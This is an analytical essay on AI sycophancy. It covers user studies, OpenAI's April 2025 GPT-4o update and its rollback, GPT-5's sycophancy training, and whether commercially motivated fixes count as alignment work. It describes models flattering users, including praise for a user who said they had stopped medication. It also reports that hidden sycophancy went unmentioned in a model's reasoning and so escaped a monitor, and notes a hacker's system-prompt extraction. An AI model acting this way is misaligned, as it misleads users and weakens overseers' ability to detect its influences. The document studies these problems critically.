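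Three points is a small effect, especially since the researchers chose these values expecting them to increase sycophancy. Another 20 values, picked at random, had effects in both directions. Still, a company could put "be supportive" in a rubric because customers like supportive assistants, and unintentionally get a more sycophantic model.

Personalisation had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users and tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Putting a long conversation about science and mathematics between the profile and the message cut the net increase to 2.4 points.

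The users were synthetic and the messages were written to invite agreement, so the results do not show how often this happens in real products. They do show that personalisation, a feature sold as making an assistant more useful, can make it more sycophantic even without further training. Some models barely reacted to the profile, so developers need not give up personalisation to avoid the problem.

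### Longer use, regret and work

To test whether people tire of repeated flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model. The sycophantic model's users consistently found their chats more helpful and felt more understood, and the feeling of being understood grew faster for them than for the neutral model's users. By the end they were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. A company that measured only how people felt about its product would miss that effect.

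About 16% of participants in the AI groups dropped out before finishing, with no significant difference between the groups. This doesn't show that sycophancy has no effect on retention, because participants were paid, with a $10 bonus for completing every session. A commercial A/B test, like the one OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update, can measure whether people come back without being paid.

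In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud (2026) examined over 500,000 interactions that real Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, often because Claude validated something it should have questioned. Users rated these conversations above average, including those where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. But they gave ratings well below average where they had acted on Claude's advice or moral verdicts, often with signs of regret.

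This suggests that users give bad advice low ratings when they notice the damage, but have no reason to if they still believe the falsehood. The data cover only users who chose to leave a rating and do not show who cancelled a subscription.

People using AI for work may notice mistakes sooner. A programmer who wrongly blames the database for a bug, and whose assistant agrees, will find the bug still there after changing the database. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with this potential for distortion were much rarer in software development than in talk about relationships, where they made up about 8%. But the preference for such conversations was consistent across subjects, so professionals may share it. Naveed and Fain had 198 other people revise emails with one of their four assistants, and the final emails were about equally good whichever one they used. None of these experiments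 recruited customers who pay for coding help, so the claim that such customers want correction rests mostly on common sense.

Personal advice, where the experiments found the strongest preference for agreement, may be only a small part of a company's business. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that about 6% of a million Claude conversations were requests for personal guidance, and that 12% of those, or about 0.7% of the total, concerned relationships. These shares may well be higher for chatbots with fewer professional users.

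### When demand favours a fix

A fix makes an assistant less pleasant but prevents some mistakes. Let d be what a user would pay, per conversation, to keep the flattery. Let e be the chance that flattery leads to a mistake, L the cost of the mistake and t the chance that the user traces it back to the assistant. The fix makes the assistant more attractive to that user if

e × t × L > d

Suppose d is $1 and e is 20% for both a programmer and a man who has quarrelled with his sister. The programmer's mistake costs $100, and he has an 80% chance of seeing that the assistant misled him, so the left side is $16 and he prefers the fix. The man's mistake leads to a lasting rift, which is as bad for him as losing $1,000, but he has only a 0.2% chance of connecting it with the chatbot's advice. The left side is then 40 cents, so he prefers the flattery despite the larger loss. The figures are invented,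 but the example shows why costly errors alone are not enough to create demand for a fix.

Obvious flattery should be easier to trace, and a model that calls every question brilliant may annoy people or embarrass the company. But users do not always notice sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites studies in which computer-generated flattery improved people's evaluations even when they knew it was insincere.

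When users rate an answer immediately, t is close to zero because they have not yet acted on the advice. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that such ratings train models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. Asking the same user a month later could produce a different signal, but only if the user had learned by then that the advice was bad.

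Lawsuits and damage to reputation can make it worthwhile for a company to reduce sycophancy even when most users would prefer flattery. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues cite news reports of lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, brought against OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. One such case can hurt a company far more than losing that user's approval. This pressure is strongest where the harm is severe and public, and it may do little about mildly bad advice on family quarrels, even if chatbots give it a million times.

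Companies can also go against their users' immediate preferences. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic says it trained newer models on guidance conversations and halved the sycophancy rate in relationship advice between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic's classifier had flagged sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The motive might have been concern for users, fear of bad publicity or both.

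Market pressure can either increase or reduce sycophancy. The same company could make its coding assistant blunter because customers lose money when it agrees with their mistakes, and its companion chatbot more flattering because customers stay longer. A sceptic who argues that a company would have reduced sycophancy anyway has to show which customers wanted the reduction, or which outside threat forced it.

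## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what followed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had started to flatter users so heavily that they were mocking it. OpenAI explained what had happened in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That November, the New York Times published a longer account, Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Together, the two accounts show OpenAI choosing between user approval, capability and candour, though they differ on some points.

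### How the update passed its tests

By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers test many small changes to post-training separately, then combine them into one model. The training combines reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight on each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

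The April update changed how the model used feedback and memory, and gave it fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It also does not explain what the primary signal rewards.

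Two changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on users' reactions scores them 0.3 and 0.8. If either change alone moves 20% of the weight to users' reactions, the candid answer still wins 0.70 to 0.56, so engineers testing each change separately would find no problem. Together the changes move 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins 0.62 to 0.60.

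OpenAI then reviewed the finished model in four ways. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly dealt with malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and tracked their ratings, choices between paired answers and usage.

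The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but no launch test for sycophancy. It had to decide whether to hold the model back because of a few people's impressions, despite the good results, and it chose to launch.

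Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

If this is right, every finalist already had good capability scores, so the choice among them depended mainly on what users liked. A company that selects models this way can end up with a sycophantic model even if sycophancy and capability are unrelated.

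### From complaints to rollback

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints began right away. When one user jokingly proposed a soggy cereal café, the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Willison's blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) highlights a Reddit user who pitched a business selling excrement on a stick and was told the idea was genius. Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the user for speaking the truth.

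The A/B test and the public reaction don't necessarily contradict each other. The test averaged the reactions of people in ordinary conversations, most of whom were reading praise of their own ideas. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who posted the worst replies to mock them. Someone who enjoys hearing that his plan is brilliant may value the praise less after seeing the chatbot praise a plan to sell excrement on a stick in the same way.

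OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

A hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before and after Sunday's edit. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that the earlier text told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the later one told it to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". Willison noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the change. But Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the system message launched with the update had unintended effects. If he was right, the reward signals were only part of the cause, and Sunday's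 edit removed another part. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions the system prompt only as a remedy.

Neither step was a new method for reducing sycophancy. Editing the prompt gives the same model different instructions. A rollback restores an older model and undoes the newer training's good and bad effects. Either can help users quickly, but OpenAI did not learn from the rollback how to keep an update's gains while removing the flattery.

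### The model OpenAI went back to

OpenAI describes the restored version as having "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the gains GG had brought in mathematics, science and coding.

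This is the most informative detail in the Times account about how capability and sycophancy are related in practice. OpenAI could choose among finished versions, each with its own mixture of skills and habits, and it apparently accepted some flattery to get better mathematics. The training that improved GG's mathematics did not necessarily make it flatter people. Engineers may have introduced the two through separate changes in the same update, and a company with more time could have tried to keep the mathematical gains without the flattery.

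The accounts also differ on how much staff knew before the launch. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the warnings never reached the formal review. The employees may also remember their warnings as clearer than they were, or the company may have played them down. OpenAI does concede that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

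The two accounts mostly agree on the technical cause. The Times reports that OpenAI's teams blamed the problem on giving too much weight to chats that users had liked. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI presents the launch as a testing failure, in which it lacked the right evaluation and misread encouraging results, while the Times focuses more on the company's growth. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had brought in audience measurement, and by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests track but does not mention that the new version did better on return visits.

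OpenAI was defending its reputation when it wrote the post-mortem. Some of the employees in the Times report spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised the launch and how the update had scored on the company's internal metrics. Neither the post-mortem nor the Times report provides documents that answer these questions.

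### Training GPT-5 against a sycophancy score

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the post-mortem a few days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.

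Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already developing sycophancy tests before the incident and decided to speed up the work. Its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. The incident may therefore have affected the timing of OpenAI's tests more than whether OpenAI built them.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in August 2025, having trained GPT-5 specifically to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety report released with the model, explains that OpenAI scored the model's replies in conversations representative of real use for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. It adds that system prompts are easy to change but have less influence than post-training. The results are below, with lower scores better.

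| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations | Change in live use, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | Not reported |

The fast version's offline sycophancy score is 64% lower than GPT-4o's, which roughly matches the fall in live use. The live figures come from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests, and OpenAI calls them preliminary. They are more convincing than the offline score because a model that had only learned to handle familiar test prompts would not do so well with real users.

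These figures don't isolate the effect of the sycophancy training, because OpenAI did not publish results for a copy of GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy reward. Capability also changed. By OpenAI's count, the fast version of GPT-5 made 26% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o in realistic conversations. The figures therefore don't show whether the sycophancy training reduced or improved the model's ability.

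A model trained against a sycophancy score may also learn to avoid only what the scorer detects. In Goldman's report, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler warned that a developer might teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler flattery was a large improvement on the crude kind, but expects training against one visible fault not to work in the long run. OpenAI does not give its grading rules in the card's section on sycophancy, so outsiders cannot tell what the scorer would miss.

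In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger thezvi judged the fast version of GPT-5 not much better than GPT-4o except for its personality and reduced sycophancy, and thought that the sycophancy "still isn't great". This is one user's impression, but it suggests that a company can change a model's personality much more than its abilities.

More formal tests covered mental health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the charity Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises. Neither test covered flattery about users' business plans or quarrels.

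GPT-4o almost never gave way to the plain medical hint, so a test like that would have shown OpenAI little room for improvement, even though users could see how much the model flattered them.

### Users who wanted the old model back

Many users disliked GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o. Surge AI, a company that runs human evaluations of AI models, describes complaints that GPT-5 was "stiff and robotic" by comparison. Some people told Surge AI they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to shut GPT-4o down when GPT-5 arrived, but within days Altman announced that paying customers could keep it and that OpenAI would watch how many used it before deciding when to retire it.

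On 3 October, OpenAI released an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) claims that the update led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards for people in distress.

That same month, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, writing that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set goals that included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal gave staff a reason to prefer whatever made people return, and HH had won its A/B test in April partly because people returned to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone proposed bringing back flattery to reach the goal.

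In mid-October, Altman wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could therefore let ChatGPT be friendlier. Customers could soon choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI had already promised a choice of personalities in its first statement on the April incident, so the idea was older than the growth goal. Such settings can make the tone warmer without making the model less honest, depending on the training behind each one.

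The next model, GPT-5.1, drew mixed reviews. According to one commentary, *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* ("glazes" is slang for "flatters excessively"), OpenAI's own figures showed the model doing worse on mental health and emotional reliance than the one it replaced.

OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people. They protested again, and some tried to recreate the model on their own computers. OpenAI responded that it had taken their liking for GPT-4o's warmth into account in GPT-5.1 and 5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is.

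The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o's manner. Since August, only people who paid and chose it over the default had been able to use it, and others who liked its manner may have been satisfied with the warmer settings on newer models. But 100,000 devoted users can make a company's decision look much less popular than it is.

### What OpenAI reports in 2026

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI included emotional reliance, a problem related to sycophancy, in its standard checks before a launch. Emotional reliance means unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. Willison complained that the company gave very little detail on what these checks contain.

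OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, includes emotional reliance in its safety evaluations but has no section on sycophancy. The same is true of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, and of *GPT-5.6* (2026), its August report on ChatGPT's new default models. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, as it promised, but readers of these reports cannot check whether the improvement it announced for GPT-5 has lasted.

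Emotional reliance is a poor substitute, because a model could encourage a lonely user to see friends and still tell him that his business plan is brilliant. The metric is still interesting in its own right because it seems not to track capability. In OpenAI's July card, scores on a medical benchmark rose with each of five successive models, from 39.6 for GPT-5.1 to 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of replies that met OpenAI's emotional reliance policy was 0.857, 0.953, 0.985, 0.915 and 0.953 for the same models in order. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the prompts come from deliberately difficult simulated conversations.

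Another test in OpenAI's July card addresses hidden sycophancy more directly, by checking whether a second model can tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning when a user's suggestion influenced its answer. On moral questions, the second model missed more cases than it did with GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.6 Sol more often reasoned about the question without mentioning the suggestion's influence. When patients had suggested their own diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the influence more openly than GPT-5.5, and the second model missed fewer cases. The test measures how visible the influence is, not how common it is, but a developer who relies on reading a model's reasoning could miss some sycophancy.

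The August report also gives an idea of what "launch-blocking" means in practice. On simulated conversations about self-harm, the new default model's score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that it had not seen more undesirable replies of this kind in online experiments. Unlike in April 2025, the online check looked for bad replies and not only for happy users. Still, the company again gave more weight to results from live use than to a warning from another test. This was not a clear breach of its promise, which had named personality and not self-harm.

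Researchers outside the companies can compare current models directly. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used language models to judge how far ten chatbots validated users who described personal and work conflicts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were low to moderate, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the worst. Personal conflicts generally drew more validation than work conflicts. The ranking gives some indication of where the companies stand in 2026, but it can't measure how much OpenAI has improved because it doesn't include the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

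Anthropic's evidence has a similar limit, because it measured the fall it reported in sycophantic relationship advice by applying its own classifier to its own models. The outside ranking is consistent with a low rate for Claude, but it ranks Opus 4.7 as more sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic's models do not always become less sycophantic as they get larger.

### Which motive decided

| Change to ChatGPT | What OpenAI had measured | What changed the behaviour | Who is known to have wanted it |
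|---|---|---|---|
| April update | Ability, safety, user preference, return visits | New post-training, including thumbs ratings as a reward | A/B users and, in the Times account, those who put metrics first |
| Prompt edit and rollback | Usage and feedback after launch | New instructions, then an older model | Vocal users and OpenAI's management |
| GPT-5 | A sycophancy score, offline and in live use | Post-training with that score as a reward | OpenAI; its safety staff worked on related problems |
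| GPT-4o kept for paying users | Protests, then usage | An old model offered again | Users attached to it |
| Personality settings | Complaints of coldness | A choice of tone | Users who found GPT-5 cold |
| GPT-4o retired | 0.1% daily use | Removal of the old model | OpenAI |

The rollback is the most famous step but one of the least informative about motive. A manager who cared only about users' welfare would have withdrawn the model on 28 April, and so would one who feared bad publicity or expected customers to leave. The decision therefore can't show which of these motives prevailed. It does suggest that alignment staff were not essential to that fix, since the public had identified the fault within two days.

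The choices where those motives conflicted are more useful. OpenAI launched HH despite its testers' doubts because users liked it, then went back to GG partly to keep the gains in mathematics and coding. The crude flattery lasted four days, but GPT-4o stayed the default until August and was still sycophantic, though less so. In these cases, OpenAI put user approval and capability ahead of reducing sycophancy. In August it did the opposite, making a less validating model the default although many users preferred the old one. It then softened that decision for paying users.

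Concern for users or fear of litigation could explain the August decision. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails from users since March, and staff were already studying emotional attachment to chatbots. Reports like these would worry a company for ethical, legal and commercial reasons.

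One company's history therefore shows that commercial pressures pushed both toward and away from sycophancy, but not which motive was decisive. The internal messages from the week of the launch would help answer that question more than any further benchmark, and the lawsuits may eventually make some of them public.

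## Whether commercially driven fixes count as alignment work

Outsiders may never learn why OpenAI made its choices, so it matters whether they need to know the motive to decide if a fix counts as alignment work. People who try to separate alignment work from capability work disagree about this. Some judge the work by its metric, some by what the method does and who else would have done it, and some only by whether models behave better.

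### Judging the work by its metric

Ren and colleagues want researchers to choose metrics that do not improve automatically with capability, rather than rely on rules about how people use them, because developers tend to ignore such rules. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions only as a control for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind and other developers have reported results on the unambiguous questions as evidence of safety, although those results mostly reflect general ability. Such misuse is also why Ren and colleagues doubt that the rule of holding the model fixed will last.

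They recommend that researchers report the capability correlation of every new safety benchmark and measure it again as training techniques change. They count a correlation below 40% as low. The correlation for sycophancy was negative in their data, so by this standard reducing it is safety work, whatever a company's reason for doing it.

Ren and colleagues also have a test for techniques, based on the "bitter lesson" of AI research that methods tuned for a fixed amount of computing power tend to lose to methods that make good use of more. They conclude that a safety technique is more valuable if it makes each larger model safer than the last without further effort.

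The correlation between a metric and capability helps a researcher choose what to work on next, but it is a bad way to classify work already done. Suppose that capability rises with scale s and that the sycophancy score is M = −s, so bigger models flatter more. Every developer then adopts a technique that turns this into M = s, and the correlation between the score and capability goes from −1 to +1. Sycophancy is now a poor choice of research topic because the technique succeeded. Ren and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers can then move on to other problems. But someone who looked only at the later models might wrongly conclude that sycophancy research had been capability work all along.

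The best-tested fix does not seem to make sycophancy depend on model size. Irpan and colleagues trained models to match their own unprompted answers, which helped the small and large Gemma models about equally, so a developer would probably have to apply the method again to each new model. However, the experiment compared only two sizes per family and was not designed to answer this question.

The best argument against judging work by its metric is that a better score may not mean less harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% rely mainly or only on pass rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it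 does. They propose multiplying the failure rate by how often the situation arises in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of requests involving self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Users make hateful requests nearly three times as often, so the estimated exposure to hateful replies is about six times higher.

Anthropic's classifier flagged 25% of Claude's relationship conversations as sycophantic. These make up about 0.7% of all conversations, so roughly one conversation in 570 contains sycophantic relationship advice. Personal guidance as a whole makes up 6% of conversations, and 9% of those were flagged, or about one conversation in 185 overall. Neither number measures severity, so a company could halve its sycophancy rate by cutting empty praise for holiday plans while its model still encouraged users who had stopped taking their medication.

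### What the method does, and who else would do it

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, judge a method by whether it improves safety beyond what would have happened by default. They compare two possible successors to a model, one safer but no more capable and the other both safer and more capable. They consider the first the clearer contribution, because extra intelligence can help or harm safety. They call the second successor's gain in capability a capabilities externality, and ask researchers to measure it alongside the safety gain.

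Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model saw in training. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones detect anomalies better. Some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count these as safety progress even though the metric tracks capability. Hendrycks also co-wrote the safetywashing paper, which would steer researchers away from such a metric. The two papers are compatible if researchers use the metric's link to capability to choose which problems to work on, and a method's own effect on safety and capability to decide whether it counts as safety progress.

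The idea of "more than by default" can be made exact. Suppose that untreated models lie close to a line, so that each extra unit of capability changes the safety score by β. A method that changes capability by ΔC and the safety score by ΔM beats the default if

ΔM − β × ΔC > 0

If β is 0.8 and a method raises both scores by 1, the left side is 0.2, a small safety gain. For sycophancy, β may be negative. If it is −0.6, a method that raises capability by 1 and leaves sycophancy unchanged scores +0.6, because a model that capable would normally flatter more. Ordinary capability work would then pass as safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika also give stricter advice, to avoid raising general capability at all, which would exclude such a method.

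They also advise researchers to weigh how neglected a problem is. Problems tend to be neglected when they involve values that markets ignore, when the harm is spread thinly across many people, or when respectable researchers do not take them seriously. By these criteria, sycophancy is neglected in only some products. Programmers who lose money when an assistant agrees with their mistakes will complain. The sister in the wedding quarrel is also harmed by her brother's flattering chatbot, but she is not a customer and never rates its replies.

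Hendrycks applied the same criteria to specific problems in a post he co-wrote for the Pragmatic AI Safety series. The post rates honest AI, meaning models that assert only what they hold to be true, as highly neglected, but predicts that this will change because the idea is "a very easy sell" to machine learning researchers. It also lists the objection that full honesty could make a model unpleasant and therefore not "economically attractive", which fits the reaction to GPT-5.

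Power-averseness is a clearer case of research that only safety concerns would fund. It means training AI agents not to acquire more resources or influence than a task needs. According to the post, this should lower general capability by default because it takes options away from the agent, and it is hard to see what military would want it. If companies fix sycophancy because customers complain, that gives little reason to expect them to pay for power-averseness. Someone who judges work by what would have happened without it will therefore give the company little credit for the sycophancy fix, and give researchers more for work on problems like power-seeking.

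This argument depends on knowing what companies would have done anyway, which is hard even in hindsight. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought others would certainly have developed it eventually, and named the OpenAI team under John Schulman that he believed had built ChatGPT. A commenter replied that, between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused lab to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The commenter put that interval at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half. The commenter also said that Schulman cared about safety too, so his choices do not show what purely commercial researchers would have done.

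If the commenter is right, a method with great commercial value can go unused for years. The argument that companies would have done the work anyway is therefore incomplete unless it includes when they would have done it. Public complaints ended the crudest flattery in GPT-4o within days, so an alignment team that had caught it first would have spared users only a few days of flattery. The restored model was still mildly sycophantic and remained the default for more than three months, so a team that had fixed that in May would have achieved much more.

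The commenter also recalled that defenders of this research used to say it would not have happened without them. They cannot claim credit for its benefits on those grounds and then excuse its costs by saying that someone else would have done the work. Critics of sycophancy research have to be consistent too. If the company would have made the fix anyway, the researcher deserves little credit for it, but also little blame for helping the company sell its product.

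### Judging the work by how models behave

Christiano does not explicitly say that motive is irrelevant, but he defends RLHF research only by its effects. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that researchers have to solve basic problems before they can study harder ones, and that a method that makes models do what people want helps with both. He is particularly interested in cases where a model seems to have information that it doesn't give its users. He includes mundane failures such as obvious untruths, provided that researchers can clearly identify them as alignment failures. In Chang's example, GPT-5.1 worked out that the answer was 15 but gave the user's answer of 7, which fits this description. Correcting this behaviour makes a model better aligned, even if the motive is commercial.

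Christiano thinks that to count as alignment work, a project using human feedback needs an argument that it addresses a real failure. He rejects a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. The April 2025 update used more feedback from users but made the model more sycophantic, so it would not qualify.

Christiano's critics in the comments were mainly worried about the harm of making AI more profitable. One attributed most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback and estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first called this unreasonable, but said he would probably agree once it was clear that the commenter was counting $200–500 billion of total investment in 2023, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the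 commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both figures are guesses, but the remaining disagreement was about the size of the effect. A fix for sycophancy is unlikely to attract investment on this scale, and could even reduce investment slightly if users like the fixed model less.

A stronger objection to Christiano's approach is that motive affects where the work stops. A company that reduces sycophancy to please its customers will probably stop when the complaints stop, or when further reductions start to lower approval. What remains may be subtle agreement that users enjoy and do not notice. Christiano considered the related worry that human feedback covers up problems by producing behaviour that only looks fine. He answered that researchers can still train models without it and study the problems there. This helps researchers inside the laboratories, but users and outside testers mostly see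 only the finished product. A company's motive is therefore useful evidence about whether it will make the next fix, even if motive doesn't matter for classifying an existing one.

### Three meanings of "capability work in disguise"

The evidence is mostly against the claim that sycophancy research is really capability work, if the claim means that the research raises benchmark scores. Training a model to match its own answers barely changed its knowledge scores, and the automated researchers' methods tended to lower instruction-following scores. A method that reduced sycophancy by improving a model's reasoning would be closer to capability work, but it would be one method among many.

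They may mean instead that the work makes the product more useful. Benchmarks are a poor guide to this, as the discussion of Christiano's post shows. One commenter, comparing ChatGPT with Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, called Sydney "economically unviable". Another user guessed that Sydney had not had RLHF. Another commenter pointed out that two models can score almost the same on ordinary test questions and still earn very different amounts once hostile users start using them. Reducing sycophancy can make a product more or less useful, depending on whether users notice the mistakes that agreement causes.

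The remaining meaning of "commercially driven" is that the company did the work for profit. The public record does not show whether profit was the main reason for the fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A fix can be commercially driven in any of these senses without anyone disguising the motive, as when a company says it fixed a fault because customers complained. Ren and colleagues describe how capability work can acquire a safety label because a famous safety team publishes it, a company wants to look responsible, or a researcher wants a grant from a funder of safety work. They suspect that some papers would look like ordinary capability research if they had slightly different wording and other authors. Their complaint is about labels, which a reader can check by ignoring the authors' names and looking at what the method changed.

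### Four interventions

| Intervention | Does the metric track capability? | Does the method raise capability or usefulness? | Would commercial pressure have produced it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback of GPT-4o | Unknown; complaints prompted it, not a score | Capability unknown; A/B users had preferred the withdrawn version | Very likely, since public complaints forced it within days |
| Reweighting reward signals, as in GPT-5 | Unknown for OpenAI's own sycophancy score | Capability unknown, because OpenAI published no copy trained without the new reward; many users liked GPT-5 less | Unknown |
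| Synthetic training data | Negatively among models from 2023–24 on questions of opinion; mixed results since | MMLU changed by −1.2 to +1.8 points when models matched their own answers; usefulness unknown | Unknown; the researchers report no use in a released model |
| Launch-blocking evaluation | Unknown; OpenAI has not published its grading rules | No direct effect, because a test does not change the model; the effect of later fixes is unknown | Complaints sped it up; why OpenAI had already started is unknown |

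No row has a firm answer to all three questions. The synthetic data experiments give the best evidence about method, but they were done outside any product. The rollback is the clearest case of commercial pressure, but nobody learned from it how to train a less sycophantic model. Nobody has yet shown that any one fix lowers sycophancy in a commercial product, leaves capability unchanged and would not have happened without alignment researchers.

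The companies could fill some of these cells easily. OpenAI could train a copy of a model without the sycophancy reward and compare the two on benchmarks and return visits. The cells on motive would be harder to fill, because a company would have to record its reasons for a fix before it learned whether users liked the result.

A launch-blocking evaluation is unusual because it can change how much difference other work makes. If a company refuses to release a model that fails, its staff have a reason to adopt whatever method works, including one that a safety researcher developed with no product in mind. This depends on the company keeping to its rule. OpenAI released a default model after a significant drop on a self-harm test, which suggests that a warning from one evaluation may not be enough to stop a launch.

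### Sycophancy and automated alignment research

The dispute over automated alignment research is partly about whether people can check alignment work without turning it into capability work. Sycophancy shows that they sometimes can, because researchers can score whether a model sides with a user's stated opinion, and greater capability has not reliably improved that score.

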